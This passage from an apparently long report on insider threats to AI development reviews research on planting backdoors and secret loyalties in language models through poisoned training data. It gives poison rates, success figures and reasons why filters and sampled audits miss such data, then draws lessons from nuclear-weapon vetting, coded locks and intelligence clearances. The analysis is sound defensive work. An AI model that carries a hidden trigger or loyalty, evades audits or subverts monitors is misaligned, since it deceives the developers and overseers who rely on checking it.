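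In these experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. This condition offers some protection against outsiders, who usually have no copy of a frontier lab's unreleased base model, but little against employees who can run the model during development. Labs also train models on text that their own models generate, so an employee could easily explain such data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model produced each synthetic example and taking special care with output from the model being trained.

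It is unclear how far subliminal learning applies to frontier training. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk may be lower for a lab that updates all of a model's weights. However, some of the clearest original results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

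Inductive backdoors are difficult to filter out for a different reason. The model infers both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising across examples, so neither has to appear in the data, and a reviewer could read every example and correctly judge each one harmless. Published attacks have also passed filters that were given an exact description of what to detect.

A lab whose filters find no poisoned data therefore has only weak evidence that a skilled insider hasn't added any. Filtering still makes crude attacks harder, as well as complicated attacks that need many examples.

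### From a trigger to a loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger compared how much data it takes to plant a simple backdoor and a narrow secret loyalty. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce a fixed sentence praising a politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase. The backdoor worked every time after 896 examples. They then used the same training method to make the model encourage users to take extreme action on the politician's behalf, but only if those users already held extreme views that would benefit the politician. This loyalty took about 60,000 example conversations, some of which taught the model when not to act, and it worked about 70% of the time.

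| Planted behaviour | Largest model tested | Poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents in pre-training | Worked at every size |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 8 billion | 100 examples in fine-tuning | 96% of triggered requests |
| Running an attacker's command | 4 billion | About 500,000 short documents in pre-training | 92.7% of prompts, within 32 attempts |
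| Fixed sentence praising a politician | 7 billion | 896 examples in fine-tuning | 100% |
| Narrow secret loyalty | 32 billion | About 60,000 conversations in fine-tuning | 70% |

The loyalty was also fragile. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data that was between 3% and 12.5% poisoned. The models showed the behaviour in 55% to 65% of test conversations similar to their training data, but in only 3 of 300 conversations run by an automated auditor. The low rate would help an attacker avoid detection, but it also suggests that the loyalty would often fail to appear when the attacker wanted it.

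Checking the data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned, which would be enough to prompt a closer look. Random samples are much less useful against a simple backdoor. If an employee hid 250 poisoned examples among a million, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 97.5% of the time, so the monitor would have to read the whole dataset.

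### What one person with write access could do today

One employee who can edit post-training data could probably plant a simple backdoor in a current model. Researchers have done this in smaller models with 50 to 900 examples, and adding clean data has done little to prevent it. A trigger that switches off the model's refusals may be the most useful kind for an attacker. Forethought considers this kind of backdoor much less worrying than a secret loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against. Forethought also warns that an attacker could use the trigger to hijack monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack.

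The employee could not be sure that the backdoor would last. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 more clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning. Planting it at the end is not always better, because developers often make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights as training finishes. Souly and colleagues found late poison ineffective under that schedule. An insider who knows the schedule can plan around both problems, but a colleague who changes it may unknowingly ruin the attack.

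More ambitious attacks have not been demonstrated. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and say it is an open question whether poisoned data could make a coding agent invent a different subtle flaw for each codebase it works on. No one has publicly shown a broad secret loyalty, let alone one that survives full post-training. The hidden-data attacks that get past filters have instilled preferences, such as a fondness for a particular country, but not a strategy for serving that country.

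Nobody knows how many examples it would take to train a broad loyalty into a model. The narrow loyalty took about 60,000 and still rarely appeared outside its training setting, so a broad one could take far more. But models sometimes generalize surprisingly broadly from small datasets, and in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same share of poisoned data was more effective in larger models. Tests on models with a few billion parameters may therefore overestimate how much data an insider at a frontier lab would need.

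## The US nuclear force: screening people and locking weapons

In 1958 an American master sergeant threatened to fire his pistol inside a bomb store at RAF Sculthorpe, a Norfolk airfield that Britain had handed over to the US Air Force. The Independent names him as Leander Cunningham, said to be under stress, and reports that he surrendered after an eight-hour siege. The authorities covered up the incident for four years. The Independent reports only that he was in the store, though in the best-known version of the story he held the pistol to a nuclear bomb. A bullet would have been very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion, but it might have set off a bomb's conventional explosives and scattered radioactive material.

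In December 1962, British MPs asked the prime minister about the incident and also gave its date as 1958, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. One asked whether doctors examined the Americans who controlled nuclear weapons in Britain. Another, Michael Foot, asked whether the prime minister had discussed new precautions with the US president.

The Pentagon's main precaution was the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, dates the programme to the early 1960s, several years after the Sculthorpe incident, so the incident was probably only one of the reasons for it. The US began fitting coded locks to some of its weapons in the same period, so it has combined vetting with technical controls for about sixty years. Government reviewers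 have examined the vetting in unusual detail.

### From records check to certification

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), a directive that newer rules have replaced, required commanders to first identify every position that gave its holder "access", meaning a chance to tamper with a weapon or damage it without anyone noticing. If the holder also had the technical knowledge to misuse the weapon, or could help to cause a launch, the position was "critical". Bomber pilots and missile crews held critical positions. Most guards and weapon handlers held "controlled" positions, which required a lighter background check. Clerks and cooks without access needed no certification. Commanders were supposed to keep the number of positions to a minimum and review the list every year.

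Each candidate then went through a background investigation. For a critical position, investigators checked records and interviewed people about the last ten years of the candidate's life. For a controlled position, a search of government records was usually enough. Officials also read the candidate's personnel file for signs of good or bad judgement, and medical staff reviewed the candidate's health records and reported anything that might be disqualifying.

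All this went to the certifying official, usually the unit's commander, who had to interview the candidate in person, separately from the routine briefing for new arrivals. The official also had to have enough contact with subordinates to keep judging their reliability. By contrast, a central office can grant an ordinary security clearance without anyone there meeting the applicant.

Most of the criteria were about fitness for the work, such as mental alertness, emotional stability and technical skill. The closest the programme came to ideological vetting was a criterion requiring a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapon duty", including toward the purpose of the PRP. The military had a practical reason for it, since a launch officer who has decided never to launch is unreliable. But a saboteur could pass the interview by faking enthusiasm, and a conscientious officer with doubts about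 nuclear strategy might fail it.

The directive also made a poor attitude grounds for removal. Its list of warning signs included arrogance, suspiciousness and "unusual happiness", which left much to the commander's discretion. The revised screening still has an attitude requirement. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) lists nine essential elements of that screening, one of which covers character and competence, including allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons.

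### Watching people after certification

Once certified, people had to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and failing to do so could count against them. They took drug tests, and some of those who handled launch codes also took polygraph tests. Criminal investigators had to tell the certifying official if they opened a case on anyone in the programme. After each medical visit, staff had to consider whether the patient's condition or treatment affected nuclear duties. People in the programme also needed the certifying official's consent to undergo hypnosis.

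The 1993 rules gave commanders three ways to take someone off nuclear work.

| Action | When a commander used it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | For a short-term problem that did not call the person's reliability into question | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary decertification | On receiving information that might affect performance or reliability | Normally up to 180 days, with extensions to 270 |
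| Permanent decertification | When the person no longer met the standards | Indefinitely, though someone removed for alcohol abuse could apply to return after treatment |

A more senior official reviewed every permanent decertification. The Pentagon insisted that removal was not a punishment, and a decertified person could still do other military work. But the decision went on the person's permanent record, so people understandably feared it.

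### What the removal figures mean

The programme covered more than 100,000 people in the early 1980s. According to GAO, it covered about 66,500 in 1990, including 1,800 civilians, and 10,603 at the end of 2016. The 2016 figure overstates the fall because the Air Force was by then screening its guards under a separate programme, which covered 36,464 people, including guards at bases with no nuclear weapons.

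Commanders permanently removed around 3 to 4% of certified people a year. In 1990, 4% would have been about 2,660 people. The usual figure for 1996 is 758 removals. If the rate was the same, between 19,000 and 25,000 people were then in the programme.

Supporters can treat these removals as proof that the screening works, since each one took a potentially unreliable person away from nuclear weapons. But everyone removed had already passed the initial checks, so a critic could call the removals late discoveries. The usual reasons included substance abuse, negligence, criminal convictions and poor health. These favour the supporters to some extent, because many of the problems probably began after certification, too late for the initial checks to detect them.

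The figures are much less informative about sabotage. The form on which each service reported its removals had six categories: alcohol, drugs, negligence, criminal or lawless behaviour, medical conditions and poor attitude. None was specifically for people who planned to misuse a weapon. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the people certified in 1990, or about seven people, was a would-be saboteur. If commanders had caught all seven in one year, more than 99% of that year's removals would still have been for other reasons. The Air Force had good reason to keep drunk technicians away from bombs, but an AI company that copied the programme to catch saboteurs would mostly remove people with ordinary problems.

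It is also impossible to work out from these numbers how many dangerous people the programme missed. Commanders will remove more people if they look harder, but also if their units have more problems. A steady removal rate could mean that the danger is constant or that commanders have settled into a habit.

### Warnings that never reached a supervisor

Formal checks were infrequent, so the programme depended on colleagues to report concerns in between. But a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters told GAO that peer reports were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors to a problem.

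Two Navy cases from 1989 suggest why. In one, a man killed himself on guard duty. He had talked to other servicemen about suicide and reincarnation, but they did not report it because he was always joking. In the other, a man's peers knew he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank too much and talked about having no problem killing anyone. None of this reached his PRP supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself. Navy investigators concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed, and noted a general reluctance to inform on fellow servicemen.

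Neither man is known to have tampered with a weapon, but both gave people they worked with every day the kind of warning that the programme was supposed to pick up. If colleagues don't report a man who talks about killing, they seem unlikely to report a quiet engineer who runs an odd script.

When GAO did its review, the rules did not require people to report their peers. The 1993 directive added this duty and warned that failing to report could cast doubt on a person's own reliability. The warning may encourage some people to speak up early, but it could also discourage anyone who has already stayed silent for a few weeks, because reporting would mean admitting the delay.

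GAO found weaknesses in the paperwork too. At one site, six of the 54 personnel files it examined showed drug use before military service. One of the six had told medical staff that he had smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times at school, about ten years earlier. The decision to certify him may have been sensible, but the official had not recorded the reasons, so nobody could tell whether two commanders were applying the same standard. The services also had different rules on repeat investigations. The Army reinvestigated both soldiers and civilians in critical positions every five years, the Air Force reinvestigated only its military staff, and the Navy had no such requirement. GAO visited only four sites, so these findings cannot show how common the problems were.

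### The missile crews who cheated

In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on proficiency tests. Missile crews hold critical positions under the PRP, so the Air Force had certified these officers as reliable. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014), led by retired general Larry Welch and retired admiral John Harvey, examined this case and a similar one in which Navy sailors at Charleston cheated on nuclear propulsion tests.

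In their review, Welch and Harvey put much of the blame for the cheating on the tests. Careers had come to depend on scores, so crews wanted the highest marks they could get, even on questions with little bearing on the job. They also found that when too many people did well, examiners made the tests harder. Welch and Harvey did not excuse the cheating, but they held that the institution had created its cause, which no background check on individual officers would have revealed.

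The scandal shows that a shared grievance can lead certified colleagues to break rules together, which is a problem for any system that relies on colleagues to check each other. These officers worked in pairs, and cheating of this kind requires people to share answers or look away. That does not mean two people who break a testing rule together would launch a missile together, or even come close. But a lab that requires two approvals for a change to training data would have the same problem with collusion if its engineers came to see the second approval as a pointless formality.

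### How the screening got in the way

Welch and Harvey were much harsher about the PRP itself. They accepted its purpose but called its implementation "enormously wasteful" and harmful, and concluded that it was not helping commanders judge whether people were fit for duty.

In some units with special conditions and many PRP positions, 40 to 50% of the people assigned failed to qualify. Each rejection could leave a post empty for 60 to 90 days, and the person who eventually filled it still needed long training. If every candidate had the same chance of rejection, a unit would lose 40 to 90 days on average before it found someone acceptable. One medical office added to the delays by re-reading the full PRP records of every new arrival, including people already in the programme, which could keep them from productive work for six to eight weeks.

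Much of the burden came from fear of inspectors, who searched years of medical and personnel records for mistakes. Commanders protected themselves by adding precautions that the Pentagon did not require. Many of them suspended people for any off-base medical or dental appointment, and a broken finger or an eye examination could also lead to suspension. By then the Pentagon had dropped most of the excessive requirements from its rules, but the reviewers found no commander who had ordered an end to the extra practices.

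All this effort went into a fairly small part of the problem. In 2010, commanders and PRP monitors told a Defense Science Board task force that they worried far more about stress from work, family and money than about the effects of medicines. Welch and Harvey heard the same answer four years later. But medical records are easier to inspect than a commander's knowledge of a subordinate's marriage.

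People could also use the screening to avoid unpleasant duties, such as a shift in a missile bunker. If they claimed to be stressed, the commander would usually suspend them as a precaution. Service members called this "playing the card".

### Medical privacy and the fear of asking for help

Under the 1993 directive, only the certifying official, the reviewing official and designated inspectors could read a person's medical records without consent. The rules recommended having a doctor present to explain the records when appropriate. Even so, someone who told a doctor about insomnia or depression had to assume that their boss might find out.

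Welch and Harvey found that some people who felt a strong duty to their team responded by putting off examinations and treatment they needed, because even a minor condition could take them off the roster and leave colleagues with more work. By common sense, the conditions the reviewers described had no bearing on reliability. People are probably more tempted to stay silent about mental illness, because they have more to lose.

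This weakens the screening, since a commander cannot act on an illness that nobody has diagnosed. The problem would be worse at an AI company, because private employers usually have no right to see their staff's medical records. They would depend even more on people reporting their own problems, and an engineer who expected to lose access for doing so would have a strong reason to stay silent.

### What changed after 2014

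The Pentagon rewrote its rules in 2015 and 2016. GAO reports that the new rules made the commander solely responsible for judging fitness and dropped the automatic temporary decertification that used to follow any worrying information. Major inspections now come every 24 months instead of every 18. Inspectors mostly ask staff how they would handle realistic situations, and Air Force inspectors open the records only if the answers reveal a gap in knowledge. Officials at one missile wing said people had become more comfortable admitting mistakes. This may be the most valuable change, since the programme depends heavily on what people choose to disclose.

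The Air Force also set up a central office to review the files of people moving into PRP jobs. Previously, the commander of the person's old unit reviewed them. These commanders often had no nuclear experience, and they applied the standards too strictly or too loosely.

Air Force guards left the PRP in 2016. They now qualify under the rules for carrying a weapon on duty, which the Air Force expanded to include all nine essential elements. The Air Force had been struggling to find enough qualified guards. During the switch, it reviewed 3,167 guards whom it had previously removed from the PRP or rejected, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83%, could now be eligible. Not all of the earlier decisions were mistakes, because some guards had since recovered from an illness and others had conditions that the rules no longer disqualified.

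By May 2021 the Pentagon had carried out 165 of the 247 actions it drew from the 2014 reviews, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). Guards liked the new standard but still worried about paperwork and about how many people it would leave available for duty. These reforms have made the screening less of a nuisance, but it is unknown whether they have made it better at identifying dangerous people. As of 2017 the Air Force had not yet assessed the effect of the new standard, and the morale surveys the Pentagon used to measure progress were unreliable, with response rates of around 40%.

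### Two people and a coded lock

The nuclear force has always combined screening with other safeguards. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of a second launch centre normally has to agree to the launch as well.

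Permissive action links (PALs) guard against collusion by everyone near the weapon, which the two-person rule cannot prevent. A PAL is a switch built into the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Senior commanders keep the codes elsewhere and send them only with an order to use the weapon. The earliest PALs were mechanical combination locks with a few digits. Later ones are electronic, take longer codes and disable themselves after several wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed five attempts, a thief guessing at random would have a one in 200,000 chance of opening it. Designers place the switch deep inside the weapon, so that anyone trying to bypass it would probably wreck the weapon first.

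The idea gained support because of American bombs in Europe. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases where allied aircraft stood ready to take off with US nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later recalled that only a young American sentry with a rifle stood between a foreign pilot and a bomb. The Air Force had screened the sentry but not the pilots, and he could not have stopped a determined group of allied soldiers. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

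PALs also guard against senior American officers. A general can pass every reliability check and still decide in a crisis that the president is wrong. Screening is a poor defence against this because generals oversee it. A lock works against an officer of any rank who does not have the code.

Many officers disliked the locks, mainly because they feared that a lost code or a broken radio link would leave them with useless weapons in a war. The Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles for this reason and relied instead on requiring several crew members for a launch. In the 1990s it added a safe that holds a launch key and opens only with a combination sent from outside the submarine.

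The most famous story of resistance concerns the Minuteman missile. Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the code that unlocked the missiles to eight zeros. He said that the launch checklist required crews to confirm that the dials showed only zeros, and that this went on until 1977. Robert McNamara, who had pushed for the locks as defense secretary, told Blair that he was shocked and outraged. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair stood by his account, and no public document settles the matter. Blair had first-hand experience of the checklists. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, but it also had access to its own classified records.

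If Blair was right, the locks were nominally in place for years but added no protection, and the country depended on the crews' reliability and the two-key rule. The people who ran the locks thought a delayed launch was a greater danger than an unauthorised one, so they had a motive to defeat the locks. AI companies should expect the same from engineers under pressure to finish a training run. xAI's code review failed in a similar way in 2025, when an employee bypassed it. Someone outside the team has to check that a control is switched on.

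### Why each defence needs the other

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, collected lessons from insider attacks in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). A main warning is that organisations should not assume background checks will solve the problem. People can change after they pass, as several cleared intelligence officers did before they became spies. Checks on character also cannot prevent employees from being coerced. In 2004, robbers in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank employees hostage and made the employees help them steal about £26 million.

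Bunn and Sagan are just as wary of relying on any other single measure. They also warn against assuming that insiders will not conspire. In one of their examples, two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi acted together to kill her in 1984.

The best argument for screening is that it reduces the danger of conspiracy. Suppose that one guard in 200 would misuse a weapon if given the chance. If commanders pair guards at random, both members will be dangerous in about one pair in 40,000. If screening removes half of the dangerous guards, the chance that both members of a pair are dangerous falls by three quarters, to one in 160,000. Even mediocre screening is therefore more useful when combined with a two-person rule. This calculation assumes that dangerous people do not seek each other out, but the bodyguards did, and the cheating missile crews may have.

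The Pentagon applied similar reasoning in its 1993 directive. Commanders could let people start nuclear work before their background investigation was finished, as long as other checks were complete. But two people with this interim status could not form a two-person team, so every team had at least one fully certified member. An AI company could easily adopt the same rule for changes to training data by barring new employees or contractors from approving each other's work.

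Locks cannot prevent every kind of misuse, so nuclear security also depends on reliable people. A PAL cannot stop a technician from damaging a weapon during maintenance, or an officer who has received a genuine code from entering it at the wrong time. The two-person rule assumes that the second person is sober, alert and willing to intervene, which reliability screening is meant to check. Similarly, an engineer who approves every change to an AI's training without reading it provides no protection.

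Technical controls can also reduce the amount of screening needed. Under the 1993 directive, people had access to a weapon if they could tamper with it undetected, which normally excluded anyone accompanied by a guard or escort. A visiting electrician with an escort therefore needed no certification. At an AI company where any engineer can edit training data without leaving a trace, nearly all technical staff would have access by that definition. If the system blocked or exposed unapproved edits, the company would need to closely screen only the people who approve edits and those who run the system.

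Nuclear weapons are in one respect easier to protect from tampering than AI models, because the nuclear force rarely needs to alter them. They spend almost their whole lives in storage or on alert, so locks that make tampering slow and difficult seldom interfere with legitimate work. Maintenance follows written procedures that a second person can check line by line. AI engineers, by contrast, change a model's data and code all day, often without knowing in advance what the right change is.

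## Security clearances and the polygraph in US intelligence

Intelligence agencies resemble AI companies more closely than the nuclear force does, because their staff have to work with sensitive material all day. Analysts can't do their jobs without access to the files, so the agencies rely heavily on judging whom to trust. Most of the insiders who betrayed the agencies stole secrets rather than corrupting anything, but researchers know far more about them than about anyone who has tampered with AI.

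### How the government grants a clearance

To apply for a top-secret clearance, a person needs a government agency or contractor to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The applicant then completes a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. The questions also cover involvement with groups that have tried to overthrow the government by force. Lying on the form is a crime, even to hide something minor.

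Investigators compare an applicant's answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and former colleagues. Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), add a polygraph test. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists separate directives on the polygraph, what staff must report and the use of public social media posts.

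Officials called adjudicators decide whether to grant a clearance. They apply *SEAD 4*, a directive issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. It took effect in June 2017, and its 13 guidelines set the same criteria for everyone who needs access to classified information or holds a sensitive position.

| Subject | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Loyalty and foreign ties | Allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference |
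| Conduct and money | Personal conduct, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour, financial considerations |
| Health and substances | Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions |
| Work and information | Handling of protected information, use of computers, outside activities |

The allegiance guideline is narrower than its name suggests. It covers support for sabotage, espionage, terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government, and sympathy with groups that pursue such aims. The directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators can only look for evidence that a person lacks it.

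Each guideline pairs facts that raise a concern with facts that may ease it. A large debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh all the reliable information they have about a person, good and bad. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls this the "whole-person concept". If doubt remains, they must refuse the clearance. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) lets contractors' employees contest a refusal.

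The foreign-influence guideline has some statistical support. In *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer examined 148 Americans caught spying up to 1998 and found that 39% had foreign relatives, well above the share among cleared staff. But in most of these cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives came from friendly countries. An AI company that turned away everyone with family abroad would lose much of its research staff to guard against a connection that seldom mattered in these cases.

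Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost to vetting on this scale. In October 2019, about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In recent years, a top-secret investigation has cost the sponsoring agency more than $5,000, so a company could investigate 5,000 employees for about $25 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. But in late 2024, the fastest 90% of new top-secret cases took about eight months on average. A lab that kept new researchers away from training data until they were cleared might release several models in the meantime.

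### Continuous vetting

Holders of top-secret clearances used to face a new investigation every five years. Between investigations, agencies relied mainly on employees to report their own arrests, debts and foreign contacts. Some convicted spies later said they had seen the interval as five years in which they could misbehave, and some planned to leave government before the next check.

Continuous vetting closes much of this gap. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce by late 2021. Computers search criminal, financial, travel and other records, and send an alert when something new appears. An analyst confirms that the record belongs to the right person and is serious enough to matter. Officials can then ask for an explanation, suspend the person's access or take no action.

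The system's weakness is that it depends on recorded events. A credit report doesn't show resentment of a manager or a change of political opinion. Besides paying for database subscriptions, the system requires analysts to sort through false alarms and millions of people to accept permanent checks on their private lives.

### What the checks missed

Aldrich Ames is the standard example of a spy who beat the polygraph. In 1985 Ames, a CIA officer, sold a Soviet embassy official the names of two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI. The price was $50,000, according to *Why Spy?* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal. He then exposed the other Soviet sources he knew of, and the Soviets executed most of them. Ames passed routine polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

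Ames also bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989, but the CIA followed up slowly, and Ames had said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994. A prompt check of his bank records would have been far more useful than either of his polygraph tests.

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, on and off, from 1979 to 2001 while working for the FBI, which never gave him a polygraph test. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash and might be a spy, but nobody investigated. The FBI later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, and kept suspecting him after he passed a polygraph. It identified Hanssen only after paying a Russian source for a file on him.

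Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985, and she became its leading Cuba analyst. She took almost nothing beyond expenses, so checks on her finances would not have exposed her. At her sentencing in 2002, she called US policy towards Cuba cruel and unfair and said she had felt a moral duty to help the island defend itself. She passed a polygraph in 1994, after Cuban intelligence had taught her how to control her reactions. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but a DIA investigator dropped the matter after interviewing her.

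Montes had openly criticised US policy in Central America as a student, so a test of beliefs might have flagged her, but it would also have flagged many other students in the 1980s. Once inside the DIA, she kept her opinions to herself.

Edward Snowden also acted on a belief. He gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013 because he thought the agency's surveillance was wrong, and his supporters regard him as a whistleblower. A contractor had reinvestigated him in 2011, and officials later judged the work inadequate, partly because nobody had properly followed up an earlier security problem at the CIA. But even a thorough investigator would have struggled to predict what Snowden would think of programmes he had not yet seen.

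The superiors of Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, saw clear warning signs. They caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and found him reading material unrelated to his job on later occasions. They told him to stop but left his access in place. He was posting secrets in an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends there. Air Force investigators concluded that some of his superiors had deliberately kept the full story from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

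Nathan Laatsch joined the DIA in 2019 and held a top-secret clearance. He worked in its Insider Threat Division, where his duties included monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted to. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, reported in *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* that the case began with a tip in March 2025. Belmore (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* that Laatsch had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer secrets, writing that he disagreed with the values of the current administration. The US government has not named the country, but ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, cited a Washington Post report that it was Germany.

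An undercover FBI agent answered him. Over about three days in April, Laatsch copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk, and on 1 May he left a thumb drive in a Virginia park. A week later he asked for foreign citizenship in return for more information. The FBI arrested him on 29 May after he handed over further documents, and no foreign government received any of them. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. The court plans to sentence him on 27 January 2027, and he could face life in prison.

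Laatsch presumably knew what the monitoring software could detect, which may be why he used pen and paper. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, studied people who had removed the department's material without permission and found that 73% of them did so without using any technology. Many hid it in a bag or in their clothes. An insider who wants to corrupt an AI model can't avoid using technology, because the change has to enter the data, code or weights, all of which a company's systems can record and protect.

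But Laatsch also had to find a buyer, and he was exposed when he approached one. Fischer found that almost 40% of spies who volunteered were caught in the act, against 7% of those recruited by someone else. Counterintelligence officers watch foreign embassies closely, so they often catch volunteers. A lone saboteur who poisons training data for their own reasons never has to contact anybody, so a lab cannot expect to catch them this way.

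### When spies acquired the motive

In Project Slammer, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed convicted spies, mostly in prison. According to Fischer, in *Espionage*, none of the 30 who had agreed to talk by the early 1990s had taken a position of trust in order to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, similarly found from public records of 150 cases that "very few" people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. They recommended concentrating on staff who already have clearances.

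Their study also shows that later checks achieved little. At least six of the 150 were screened while they were spying and kept their clearances. About a quarter had suffered a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy, and investigators could not have found those crises in a file from years earlier.

Checks at hiring can still be useful despite these findings. They may be one reason that so few spies arrive with a plan, because they turn away some applicants who have one. Chinese intelligence paid an American, Glenn Shriver, about $70,000 while he applied for US government jobs. He lied during the CIA's screening, never got the job and went to prison. Both studies also cover only known spies, and an agent whom a foreign service trained and placed in the job, as Cuba did with Montes, may be better at avoiding discovery than an employee who turns to spying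 after being hired.

Whether an insider joined with intent can also depend on which job counts as the start. Snowden had worked in intelligence for years before his last post, with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and he told a newspaper that he took that job for the access it gave him. Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than four weeks in the summer of 2022. By August he was sending excerpts of classified documents to someone he believed was a Russian agent, according to MCAC's *Former NSA employee from Colorado sentenced to 21+ years for attempted espionage*. Because the gap was so short, he may well have had the motive when he joined.

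A person can also hold a belief for decades before it leads to a crime. Ben-Ami Kadish grew up in British Palestine and fought for Israeli independence before he became an engineer at a US Army arsenal in 1963. From 1979 to 1985 he let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement. A loyalty test in 1963 could have detected his attachment to Israel, but most people with that attachment would never have spied, and he worked for 16 years before the period in which prosecutors said he did.

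### Money, loyalty and grievance

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended this research to 209 people who began spying or committing related offences in that period. Herbig identified a main motive for each person. One of these motives, "divided loyalties", means putting another country or cause before the United States, and is the closest to what ideological vetting is meant to find. Another, disgruntlement, usually means resentment over treatment at work.

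| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Other, such as pleasing a friend or coercion | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Over the whole period, money was the main motive for about half of the offenders, loyalty for a quarter and grievance for an eighth. In the most recent group, loyalty was almost as common as money. Loyalty's share rose partly because Herbig included offences such as leaks, illegal exports and economic espionage, which became a larger share of the cases. She also warns that ranking motives is subjective, since spies tend to describe themselves favourably after their arrest.

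Most of the recent offenders had several motives. Counting motives of any strength, 37 of the 67 acted at least partly for money, 30 from divided loyalties and 20 from grievance. People could also want money for different reasons. Ames said he cared about it because of how it reflected on him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." Background investigators look for debts, but financial records are much less likely to reveal a need to feel successful.

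Even a perfect test of loyalty, given at the right time, would have missed the 43 recent offenders whose main motive was different. If it had caught everyone for whom loyalty played any part, it would still have missed 37. A cruder test based on birthplace would do worse, because 13 of the 30 people with divided loyalties were born in the United States.

A real test would also have to cover the right loyalty. Communism was the obvious subject in the 1940s, a decade for which Fischer counted 12 ideological cases, but he counted only nine more by 1991. Montes acted for Cuba and Kadish for Israel, while Snowden objected to surveillance and Laatsch to the administration. A questionnaire broad enough to flag all four would also flag a large share of the American public. It would also raise legal problems for a government employer, since disagreeing with an administration is not disloyalty to the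 country.

Some spies do not know whom they are serving. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sold secrets to a businessman who told him they were going to Taiwan, when they were actually going to China. Bergersen could have truthfully said he had no sympathy for Beijing. Asking about money and gifts would have been more useful, because the businessman was paying for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there.

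An AI company could try to settle disputes over resources early, which might have helped at ByteDance. But grievance was the main motive in only 10 of Herbig's 67 recent cases, so the company would still have to deal with insiders who act out of greed or conviction.

### The arithmetic of the polygraph

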